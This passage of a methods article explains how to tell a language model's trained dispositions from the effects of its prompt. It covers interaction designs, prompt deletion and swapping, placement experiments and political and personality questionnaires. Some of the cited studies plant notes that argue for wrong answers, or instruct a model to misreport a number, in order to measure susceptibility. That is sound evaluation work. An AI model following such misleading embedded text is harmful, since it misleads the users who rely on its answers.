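interaction = [*B*(*a*, *p*₁) − *B*(*a*, *p*₀)] − [*B*(*b*, *p*₁) − *B*(*b*, *p*₀)]

The interaction is the difference between the two prompt effects, or how much more the added line changes A than B. These invented results have 200 answers per cell:

| | Without the line | With the line | Prompt effect (points, 95% interval) |
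|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 62% | 52 ± 8 |
| Model B | 8% | 14% | 6 ± 6 |
| A minus B | 2 | 48 | 46 ± 10 (interaction) |

The 95% confidence interval around a prompt effect is ±1.96 √[*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n* + *r*₀(1 − *r*₀)/*n*], where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the rates with and without the line and *n* is the number of answers per cell. The interval for the interaction is wider because it includes the uncertainty of all four cells.

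Without the line, the two models behave almost alike, so A has no general habit of avoiding alcohol. B received the same line and barely changed, so the line isn't enough by itself to cause the behavior. A's behavior is conditional, since its training made the behavior possible and the prompt triggered it.

"Training" here covers everything that makes the two sets of weights different, including the models' size and the text they first learned from, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of A's safety training. The conclusion also depends on the content of the added line. If it had been "Never suggest alcohol", the same numbers would show only that A obeys that instruction more often than B.

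Other results would lead to other conclusions, as these invented rates show:

| Model A, without and with the line | Model B, without and with the line | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 62% | 8%, 60% | The text produces the behavior in both models |
| 60%, 62% | 8%, 10% | A has the habit under both prompts, and B doesn't |
| 60%, 62% | 58%, 61% | Both models have the habit, or the questions invite it |

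An interaction measured in percentage points can be an artifact of the models' different starting rates. Suppose a prompt raises one model's rate from 50% to 75% and another's from 2% to 6%. The rates rise by 25 points and 4 points, but the odds (the rate divided by one minus the rate) roughly triple in both models. In the Fennick example, the odds rise about fifteenfold in A and only about twofold in B, so the interaction holds on both scales. Reporting all four rates lets readers check both scales.

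The interval formula also treats every answer as independent. If the 200 answers are ten replies to each of twenty questions, replies to the same question will resemble one another, and the correct interval will be wider than the formula gives. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) compares conditions within each question, then resamples the questions to see how much the average difference depends on which questions were chosen. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) resamples whole scenarios for the same reason.

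### Other changes to the prompt and the model

Adding one line to two models is the simplest version of the experiment. Other changes separate other causes. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training.)

| Change | Question it helps answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one instruction | Does the behavior depend on this line? | Other lines may replace or mask its effect |
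| Paraphrase the instruction | Does the meaning matter, or only certain words? | The paraphrase may change the meaning |
| Swap prompts between models | Does the behavior follow the prompt or the model? | A prompt may name the wrong model or missing tools |
| Ask for the opposite | How hard is the behavior to turn off? | The model may be bad at following that instruction |
| Move the text to the user message | Does it matter that the text is in the system prompt? | Its position and wording may change too |
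| Test earlier checkpoints | When in training did the behavior appear? | An early checkpoint may not handle chat prompts properly |
| Use open weights | Could hidden text or a silent update explain the result? | The result may not apply to closed models |

**Deletion** can be misread in two ways, as a worked example in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows. The prompt asks how long some workers need to finish a puzzle. The researchers divided it into three parts: the puzzle's size and the workers' speed, a requirement to convert the answer's units, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated. They collected five answers to the full prompt and five after each deletion.

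All five answers to the full prompt were 1. Without the conversion requirement, all five changed, four to 60 and one to 30. Removing the instruction to report a smaller number changed none of the answers. But the researchers explain the single 30 as the model following that instruction, so the instruction may have had an effect that was visible only once the conversion requirement was gone. Deleting the size and speed, which the model needed to work out an answer, changed only one of the five answers, because the model guessed small numbers that were often 1. So an unchanged answer doesn't establish that the deleted text was irrelevant.

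Five answers per condition are also too few to detect anything but very large effects. If one answer out of five changes, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, which could itself change the assistant's behavior. Replacing the line with one of similar length that doesn't make the request helps to rule this out. Besides deleting an instruction, *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) replaces it with a sentence describing itself as background, an optional suggestion, or a related remark that requires nothing. Ni's control is a paragraph of everyday sentences about as long as the text being tested. For Fennick's third sentence, a neutral replacement could be "Fennick sells pans, pots and knives in its shop and on its website." If the assistant still puts Fennick pans first, the name alone may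 be enough to cause this.

**Paraphrases** should change only the wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. "Recommend our products first" is a poor paraphrase of Fennick's sentence because it drops the condition that the product must suit the customer.

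The researcher then has to separate the effect of wording from random variation between answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this by asking each question ten times with one wording and once with each of 30 wordings. If the answers vary about as much in both cases, there is little sign of a wording effect. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes that its figure for the effect of wording is an upper limit, since it can include variation between runs.

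How much a prompt's wording matters depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variation in originality on creative tasks to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, the shares are 4% and 34%, so a difference in idea counts between single answers to two prompts would mostly reflect chance.

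**Swapping prompts** between products tests whether a behavior changes with the system prompt. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues gave eight models a sum of money and asked how they would split it with another participant. The system prompts included an empty one, three very short ones and the product prompts of DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Under each prompt, every model answered ten wordings of the question ten times each.

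Most models tended to split the money equally. DeepSeek's prompt made several of them more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, so generosity under that prompt can't be due to DeepSeek's training alone. Grok's prompt had a similar effect on Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's prompt had little effect on any model. Claude 3 Haiku behaved much the same under all eight prompts, which suggests a trained tendency.

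The details are less certain. The paper lists Llama as one of the models that DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts made more generous, but also as one that didn't change significantly. The product prompts came from a community collection, and some were written for a different model version than the one tested, such as the Grok 2 prompt used with Grok 3 mini. Each model also extracted the final split from its own answers. A single independent grader would have been better, because differences in how models read their own answers could look like differences in generosity.

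**An instruction to do the opposite** tests how firmly a behavior is fixed. If Fennick's assistant still offers further help after reading "Never end with an offer of help", training is the likely cause, provided the model follows comparable instructions. Laddha and colleagues check whether a model can follow each of their conflicting instructions by giving it each one alone. If the offers stop, the behavior may still be a trained disposition, because such a disposition only has to appear when the prompt doesn't mention the behavior.

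**Earlier checkpoints and open weights** let researchers control the model as well as the prompt. If a behavior appears under the same prompt after one stage of training but not before it, that stage probably caused it. This test is much more specific than comparing two companies' models, but the developer has to release the checkpoints. With open weights, researchers can also print the full input and repeat the test years later on the same model. The chat template may still limit which message arrangements they can test. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that isn't first, so Laddha and colleagues had to leave out one of their four arrangements.

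### The same text in a different place

Researchers often move text from the system prompt to the user's message to see whether it has a different effect there. The best-known test of this kind, *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), used 50 demographic descriptions, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "union leader". It covered six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

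The researchers identified the user in one of five ways: not at all, by name of the group in the system prompt or the user's message, or through typical preferences and habits in either place. They then asked the models to describe all 50 groups in 200 words each, and a separate program rated how negative each description was. For each described group *j*, they took the range across audiences *i*:

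*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the negative sentiment when the model describes group *j* to a user from group *i*. A high *B*ⱼ means that the description of group *j* depends heavily on who is asking. The bias under a given condition is the average of *B*ⱼ over all described groups. The table shows how much higher the bias was when the system prompt named the group than when the user's message did.

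| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain a status quo of inequality and exploitation. It described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from left and right, when the user's message gave this identity instead. In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases in each of 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should receive an organ transplant first. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than naming it in the user's message did.

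Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to placement, but the wording changed too. The user's message contained "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt contained "You are talking to" followed by the group, then an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could lead a model to adopt a socialist view of centrists whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. It may also explain why some models answered as if they belonged to the user's group, which the researchers regard as a puzzle about how models process system prompts.

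The study shows that the complete system prompt made these 2024 models more partisan than the complete user message did. Isolating the effect of placement would require two more conditions, the system prompt without the extra sentence and the user message with it. Comparing all four conditions would show the effect of the sentence, the effect of placement and any interaction between them.

Newer studies compared the same text in system and user messages, and their results don't support a general rule that system prompts have more influence. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly, adding a note that argued for a wrong answer. The note appeared at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options. Moving it from the system message to the top of the user's message changed its role but barely changed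 its position, and the error rate changed by only a few points.

Position mattered much more, and its effect depended on the content. When the note simply claimed that the answer was, say, B, the error rate was 10.9% with the note in the system message and 21.7% with it after the options. When the note also gave a persuasive false argument, the error rate was higher with the note before the question (67.2%) than after the options (40.4%). Ni measures this reversal as a difference between differences, like the interaction above, but compares two versions of the note instead of two models. Adding the argument shifted the effect of placement by 32 to 35 points, and by 24 to 28 points in a second, independently worded set of prompts.

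Laddha and colleagues found a larger effect of the role itself. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, for example about which tool to call first or where to save a file. The operator's policy came first, either in the system message or in a user message labeled as operator policy. In all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. The gap was 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off, which Ni also tested. The effect of moving text out of the system prompt may therefore depend on whether the text offers an answer or gives an order, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

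The effect of moving instructions from the system prompt to the user's message also depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same block of rules in the system prompt and before the task in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. *Style Amnesia* (2025) reports that most models that speak aloud failed to follow instructions about speaking style when these were in the system message. GPT-4o did about 30% worse at following an instruction to sound sad when it was in the system message than when it was in the user's message.

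A researcher who wants to test the effect of the system role should move the exact text of the system prompt to the top of the first user message. Putting it after the question would also test the effect of position.

### Choosing the set of prompts

Anyone who claims that a model has a trained disposition has to define the set of prompts the claim covers precisely enough for others to test it. "Model A ends its replies with an offer of help" is too broad to check. With a narrower claim, such as "Model A ends most replies with an offer of help under customer-service prompts of up to 500 words that don't mention how to end a reply," others know where to look for exceptions.

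To sample such a set, the researcher first defines which prompts belong to it, excluding any that request or forbid the behavior. The researcher then lists features that could matter, such as the type of business, the length, the tone and whether the assistant has tools, and draws prompts at random for each combination. Published prompts and leaked collections can supply realistic examples. Prompts written by one person or one language model may share habits of style, so it helps to use several sources.

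More prompts are usually worth more than more answers per prompt. If the rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ, and the researcher collects *n* answers under each of *k* prompts, the standard error of the average rate is approximately

√[σ²/*k* + *v*/(*kn*)]

where *v* is the average of *r*(1 − *r*) over the prompts' rates. Take an invented model with an average rate of 50% and a σ of 15 points. Ten prompts with 100 answers each give a 95% interval of about ±10 points. Ten times as many answers under the same ten prompts narrow it only to ±9. But the original 1,000 answers, spread over 40 prompts, give less than ±6.

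The average can hide exceptions, so the report should also include the lowest and highest rates. Even if the behavior appears under all 40 randomly drawn prompts, it could be absent under about 7% of prompts of that kind.

Researchers should leave some prompts unused until they have settled on a conclusion. Laddha and colleagues looked for patterns in a random half of their scenarios and tested them on the other half. They also wrote down their findings on the Qwen 3 models before measuring whether those findings held for Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss. This protects against choosing, after seeing the results, the set of prompts that makes a disposition look strongest.

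### HumanAgencyBench under four prompts

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to many models to study how assistants treat users' independence. It measured six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote the test messages, and another, o3, scored each reply by subtracting points for listed faults.

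The researchers ran 600 tests, 100 per behavior, on nine models from 2026 to check whether the scores depend on the system prompt. They used four conditions. The first had no system prompt, and the second asked for a "helpful, accurate, and respectful assistant". The third, the autonomy prompt, asked the model to support the user's autonomy without taking control of important decisions, manipulating values or encouraging dependence. The fourth, the direct prompt, asked it to follow requests efficiently and avoid unnecessary caveats and follow-up questions. Each of the two gaps in the table is the autonomy score minus the direct score.

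| Model | No prompt | Helpful | Autonomy | Direct | Overall gap | Gap on deferring decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 66.3 | 16.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 35.5 | 21.1 | 48.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 39.6 | 11.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.6 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 32.1 | 14.8 | 39.6 |
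| GPT-5.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 35.3 | 13.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 29.9 | 9.0 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 25.1 | 16.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.9 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 28.6 | 14.5 | 46.8 |

Deferring decisions was the behavior most sensitive to the prompt, with an average gap of 30.1 points, and correcting misinformation was the least sensitive, at 2.8. The effect also depended on the model. The same change of prompt moved DeepSeek-V3.2 by 51.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.2, a difference of 48.2. With only 100 tests per behavior, the uncertainty is about ±18 points by a cautious estimate based on the main study's standard errors. The difference between the models is therefore well beyond chance, but Sonnet's 3.2-point gap could be due to chance.

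The autonomy prompt names this behavior, so DeepSeek's higher score partly reflects obedience, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. The average gap was 18.6 points across the three behaviors that the prompt names, compared with 8.8 for the other three. The interaction therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek lacks respect for users' decisions in general. Sonnet's small gap might reflect a stable disposition, or the model might already defer so often under the direct prompt that its score has little room to rise.

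The two Claude models led under all four prompts, at least 21.4 points ahead of every other model, though they changed places under the autonomy prompt. The order of the lower-ranked models depended more on the prompt. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna was seventh and GPT-5.4 mini was last, but they swapped positions under the autonomy prompt. Differences of a few points between such models may be due to chance. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the system prompt shifts scores but doesn't account for the lead of the best models. That conclusion is sound for these four short prompts, but long product prompts could have other effects.

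Their main results cover 25 older models without a system prompt and include a comparison close to a checkpoint test. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. On asking clarifying questions, the June version scored 1.1% and the October version scored 66.9%. Unless Anthropic's API added different hidden text, this difference must come from training. Yet the October version's score dropped with almost any addition to the query, even a request to be a helpful assistant or to keep the answer short. Testing under only one prompt condition would not have revealed that the trained habit was fragile.

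### What to record

Others can repeat a prompt experiment only if they know what every cell contained. The record should include:

- the full text of each prompt, the message and position it was in, and whether the researcher omitted the system field or sent it empty;
- the chat template, with any date or default message it adds, or the name of the API provider if the template isn't visible;
- the exact model version and the date and time of the calls;
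- the temperature, reasoning setting, length limit and any tools;
- every question, the number of answers to each, and how the researcher chose both the questions and the prompts;
- the scoring rules, with the grader's model name and instructions if a language model did the scoring;
- the rate in every cell, the intervals, and whether they come from resampling answers, questions or prompts;
- refusals, unfinished answers and answers that nobody could score, counted separately for each cell;
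- every prompt the researcher tried, including those left out of the final analysis, and which predictions came before the results;
- the answers themselves, so that others can score them again.

In Ni's experiment, the model left answers unfinished most often under the strongest advice, so excluding those answers could have distorted the comparison. Ni therefore calculated each difference twice, first counting every unfinished answer against the effect and then counting every one in its favor. Where the range between the two results included zero, Ni made no claim about the effect's direction.

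## Measuring values, personality and political leaning under different prompts

Claims about a model's political leaning, personality or values are usually based on its answers to a questionnaire. Those answers can change with the system prompt, the wording of the questions, the language and what users reveal about themselves. A score from a single prompt therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned a disposition in training.

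### Questionnaires and writing tasks

The best-known political questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 statements. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the site returns two scores between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). The scoring formula is private, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers. By their count, 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither.

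In a personality inventory, respondents describe themselves. The Big Five Inventory, which *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) uses on models, measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", from 1 to 5. To measure values, many researchers use the Portrait Values Questionnaire. According to *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), it briefly describes 40 people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them.

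Models don't always answer psychological questionnaires written for humans. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models and got no usable answer to 13.3% of the items (37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2). Models most often failed to answer items about extraversion, emotional stability and loyalty, but answered nearly all items about dominance or cruelty. The researchers asked each question up to five times and kept the first valid answer, so a model could decline four times and still receive a score.

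In open writing tasks, the model answers in its own words, and a person or another model then judges the stance. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, trained a classifier to label answers to political statements as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. If a model agrees with *A* statements from political side *d*, disagrees with *D* and is neutral on *N*, then

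Bias(*d*) = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*)

total bias = [Bias(right) − Bias(left)] / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 0, because its agreement with left-leaning statements cancels its agreement with right-leaning ones. The result also depends on the classifier. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of their data because the classifier's confidence in its labels was too low.

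*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the values a model shows on questionnaires often differ from those it shows in open-ended conversation. A model could therefore answer a questionnaire consistently and still write essays with a different slant.

### The criticism of the Political Compass

Röttger and colleagues made the most influential criticism of the Political Compass Test in 2024. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), they found that models' answers flipped when the researchers forced them into the multiple-choice format, and changed again with small paraphrases or when the models could answer freely. A year earlier, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) had reported the same problem with personality tests, where the same model got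 significantly different scores when asked the same questions in three equivalent ways.

Kamal and colleagues gave the ten prompts from the 2024 paper to four open models and compared the effect of wording with that of technical settings such as temperature. The settings made almost no significant difference. Wording strongly affected the economic scores and had a less consistent effect on the social ones. On a similar test called 8 Values, wording affected every score of every model. These significance tests show that wording affects the scores, but they don't measure by how many points.

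In a second experiment, which casts more doubt on the test, the researchers trained the models further on either political or neutral text. Training on neutral text significantly changed every model's social score in at least three of four tasks, about as often as training on political text did. The score therefore probably measures something besides politics. But Kamal and colleagues go too far when they say that humans, unlike models, give the same answers however a question is framed. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, cite political science research that finds framing effects in people too.

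The questionnaire itself has faults. Faulborn and colleagues object that its makers have published little about how they developed or tested it, and that it includes irrelevant statements such as "Astrology accurately explains many things." Debevc and colleagues calculated that someone who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social scale. A model could therefore look authoritarian just by always picking that option, regardless of the statements' content.

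To cancel this effect, Debevc and colleagues averaged over versions with the options in reverse order. But random answers then produce a score near the center, just as moderate views do. Their smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the center whatever political role they gave it, and its individual answers leaned left or right no more consistently than random answers would. A score near the center is therefore poor evidence of neutrality, especially for a small model.

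### What a persona prompt can show

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person. If "Answer based on a right ideology" produces right-wing answers, the model can play that role, but its default leaning could still be almost anything. A default leaning is in doubt if a neutral rewording changes the score a lot, as is a comparison such as "model A is further left than model B" if neutral prompts change the order of the models.

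Researchers have studied personas most. In two of the experiments in *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt. They told models to take a left or right position, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. In the second experiment, the prompt also included specific positions on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration.

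Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few answers between the left and right prompts, even with the nine positions spelled out. Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano changed many more. But in these three, the average probability of a "yes" moved much less than the number of questions on which "yes" was the more likely answer. This would happen if the probability of a "yes" was near 50% on many questions, since a move from 49% to 51% flips the more likely answer but barely changes the average.

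The weak effect may be partly due to the test format. Each user message required a one-word answer and gave four non-political examples, which could have drawn the model away from its role. When the researchers replaced these with four political questions and answers, many models shifted substantially, mostly on economics. But when they reversed the meaning of the test questions, most models moved in the opposite direction from what was expected, so part of the original shift probably wasn't political. Bianchi and colleagues measured how far the two roles can push a model apart, but they didn't measure its starting position with a neutral prompt.

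Other studies found stronger effects with more detailed personas. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass test to seven open models, using 200,000 invented personas. Adding a right-authoritarian label to the personas moved every model in the intended direction. A left-libertarian label moved three of the four smaller models right on economics instead of left. When Debevc and colleagues gave models an authoritarian-left persona, 74% of the economic answers leaned left, as requested, but only 48% of the social answers leaned authoritarian. These figures exclude the 1B model.

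Prompts can easily change a model's personality scores. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025), the correlation between the scores requested in the prompt and those measured by the questionnaire was close to 1. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The persona explained 92.3% of the variation in the models' self-reported scores, and the choice of model explained 0.3%. These shares depend on the personas in the study. Because the personas ranged from few symptoms to many, they were bound to explain most of the variation. In a study with only neutral prompts, the choice of model would explain a larger share.

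### Neutral rewordings

There is much less evidence on neutral changes to the system prompt. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models half of the survey answers from each of 100 people and asked them to predict the rest. The system prompt began "You are a consistent survey respondent", and some versions added a sentence about keeping to the person's values and earlier answers. These additions made little difference. Changing "consistent" to "inconsistent" made the models agree with the real answers less often than chance, so they did react to the system prompt. Since the models were predicting other people's answers, the experiment provides little evidence about how stable their own scores would be.

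Most other evidence comes from changes to the user's message. Shao and colleagues kept the system prompt the same and compared two matched wordings of their instructions. Answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini changed relatively little, while those from some other models changed more, sometimes in only one of the two test languages. Scores on a questionnaire about moral foundations, such as fairness and loyalty, changed most, while scores for dominance and sadistic impulses were fairly stable. They ran the first wording in April 2026 and the second in June, so model updates may explain some of the differences.

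Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. That is enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but not to move a model from one end of the scale to the other. Letting the models write a free answer before choosing an option also shifted their scores systematically.

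The order of the questions also matters when a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and that how strongly they do so can depend on the model and the system prompt. Two system prompts could then produce different scores because one makes the model stick more closely to its first few answers. Shao and colleagues avoided this by sending each item as a separate request.

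### Whether models keep their order

None of these studies gives models the same inventory under several neutral system prompts and reports whether their ranking changes. The closest test, in HumanAgencyBench, measured behavior instead. The two Claude models ranked highest under all four prompts, but some lower-ranked models changed places.

The results of Debevc and colleagues allow a rough check for politics. The table shows how often each model's preferred answer leaned libertarian-left, first without a persona and then when told to answer as a centrist. Answering at random would give 50%.

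| Model | Economic, no persona | Economic, centrist | Social, no persona | Social, centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 64% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 65% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 59% | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 56% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 53% | 57% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 56% | 55% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

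The order hardly changed between the two conditions, with a rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.88 for economics and 0.99 for social questions. The centrist prompt mainly made answers milder. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of economic answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, while the direction of its answers changed much less.

This is a fairly easy test for the models to pass. They range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones answer more consistently, so part of the ranking reflects ability rather than politics. A centrist role is also a persona, although a mild one. Each figure averages hundreds of combinations, so the table can't show how often a single prompt would have reversed the order of two neighboring models.

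Shao and colleagues found that models remain recognizable when they repeat a test. A classifier using both the answers and the non-answers to the questionnaires could tell which of the nine models had produced them about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When trained on the English answers, it could identify the model from its Chinese answers up to 78% of the time. But the researchers trained and tested the classifier only on the first wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether models are just as recognizable under the second.

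### Whether the leaning belongs to the model

Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that political scores describe an interaction rather than a property of the model. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) similarly argues that a model's personality isn't fixed, because its test results vary widely when the test is repeated or the input changes.

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, who studied how users influence ten models. In one experiment, they changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, toward the side that uses the term. The open models switched sides in 16.9% of the paired questions, and the closed models in 4.2%. In another experiment, they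 described the user as liberal or conservative. Answers to the two kinds of user differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by up to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues conclude that political stance "is not a fixed property of LLMs". This is convincing if "fixed" means the same for every user. But a model can have a default leaning and still adapt to its users, which would be conditional behavior in the sense used earlier. The loaded terms are not neutral rewordings, because a model can infer something about the user's politics from the choice between "undocumented" and "illegal". The researchers themselves recommend measuring both a model's baseline stance and how far users can move it.

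Researchers on the other side hold that a stable tendency remains after averaging over prompts. Most of the models Debevc and colleagues tested leaned libertarian-left on average across all combinations. Faulborn and colleagues gave 11 older models 89 statements, each in 30 versions combining three wordings with ten ways of asking. The scores were often unstable, but the models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than the base models. Both kinds received the same prompts, so this difference must come from the weights. For personality, *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which models' Myers-Briggs types varied with the order of the options but became consistent after averaging 30 tests.

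A stable average can still measure the wrong thing. A model that tends to agree with any statement will do so under most prompts, and averaging won't remove the habit. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) offers a test for this. Inventories often ask about a trait in both directions, for example with "I am often anxious" and "I am usually calm". Let θ be a model's anxiety and *b* its tendency to agree. Its average agreement is roughly θ + *b* on the first kind of item and −θ + *b* on the second. If θ and *b* are independent, the covariance of these two averages across models is

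Cov = σ*b*² − σθ²

If models differ mainly in anxiety, those that agree more with items describing anxiety will agree less with items describing calm, so the covariance between the two kinds of item will be negative. If models differ mainly in their tendency to agree with any item, the covariance will be positive. According to the paper, models differ mainly in their tendency to agree, which would mean that many reported differences in personality are differences in how models use the answer scale.

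A general tendency to agree can't explain the political results of Debevc and colleagues, because their measure gives equal weight to statements where agreement indicates opposite political leanings. The evidence for a default leaning is therefore stronger for politics than for personality, at least in the larger open models they tested. The political leaning they found is moderate. Even Gemma 3 27B, the most consistent model when given no persona, answered against its overall leaning on about three statements in ten.

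*Value Portrait* (2025) addresses the same problem for values. It averages each model's ratings over six prompts, three of which reverse the order of the options. It then subtracts the model's average rating across all items from its score on each value, so that the results show which values the model ranks above others, even if it rates everything highly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared four standard questionnaires with *Value Portrait*'s scenarios, in which models respond to realistic user requests, and concluded that the questionnaires misrepresent how models behave. A leaning that holds across many prompts may therefore still apply only to the kind of task used to measure it.

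### Reporting a score as a distribution

A report can give the distribution of scores over a stated set of neutral prompts instead of a single score. These invented economic scores come from two models under six system prompts, none of which mentions politics. Negative scores are left of center.

| System prompt | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | −2.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
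| Cookware shop | −3.6 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Bank | −1.8 | −2.5 | 0.7 |
| School | −2.9 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Travel agency | −2.3 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Average | −2.7 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The 95% interval around an average is ±*t* × SD / √*k*, where *k* is the number of prompts and *t* is 2.57 for six prompts. This gives −2.7 ± 0.7 for A and −2.0 ± 0.4 for B. Both models lean left under every prompt, so the claim that they lean left is well supported for prompts of this kind. The claim that A leans further left is not well supported, because the order reverses under the bank's prompt and the interval for the difference, −0.7 ± 0.8, includes zero. A researcher who had used only the cookware shop's prompt would have reported a gap twice the average.

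If a right-wing persona moved model A to +4, the report should give that score separately from this table, as a measure of how far the model can be steered.

Debevc and colleagues also divide the variation in a score *C* over prompts *s* into two parts:

Var(*C*) = E*s*[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var*s*(E[*C* | *s*])

The first part is the variation in the model's answers under a single prompt, averaged over all the prompts. The second is the variation between the prompts' average scores. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so the first part disappears. But the second part tends to grow, because the prompt's wording determines which answer the model gives when two are almost equally likely. Getting the same answer a hundred times at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence of a firm view.

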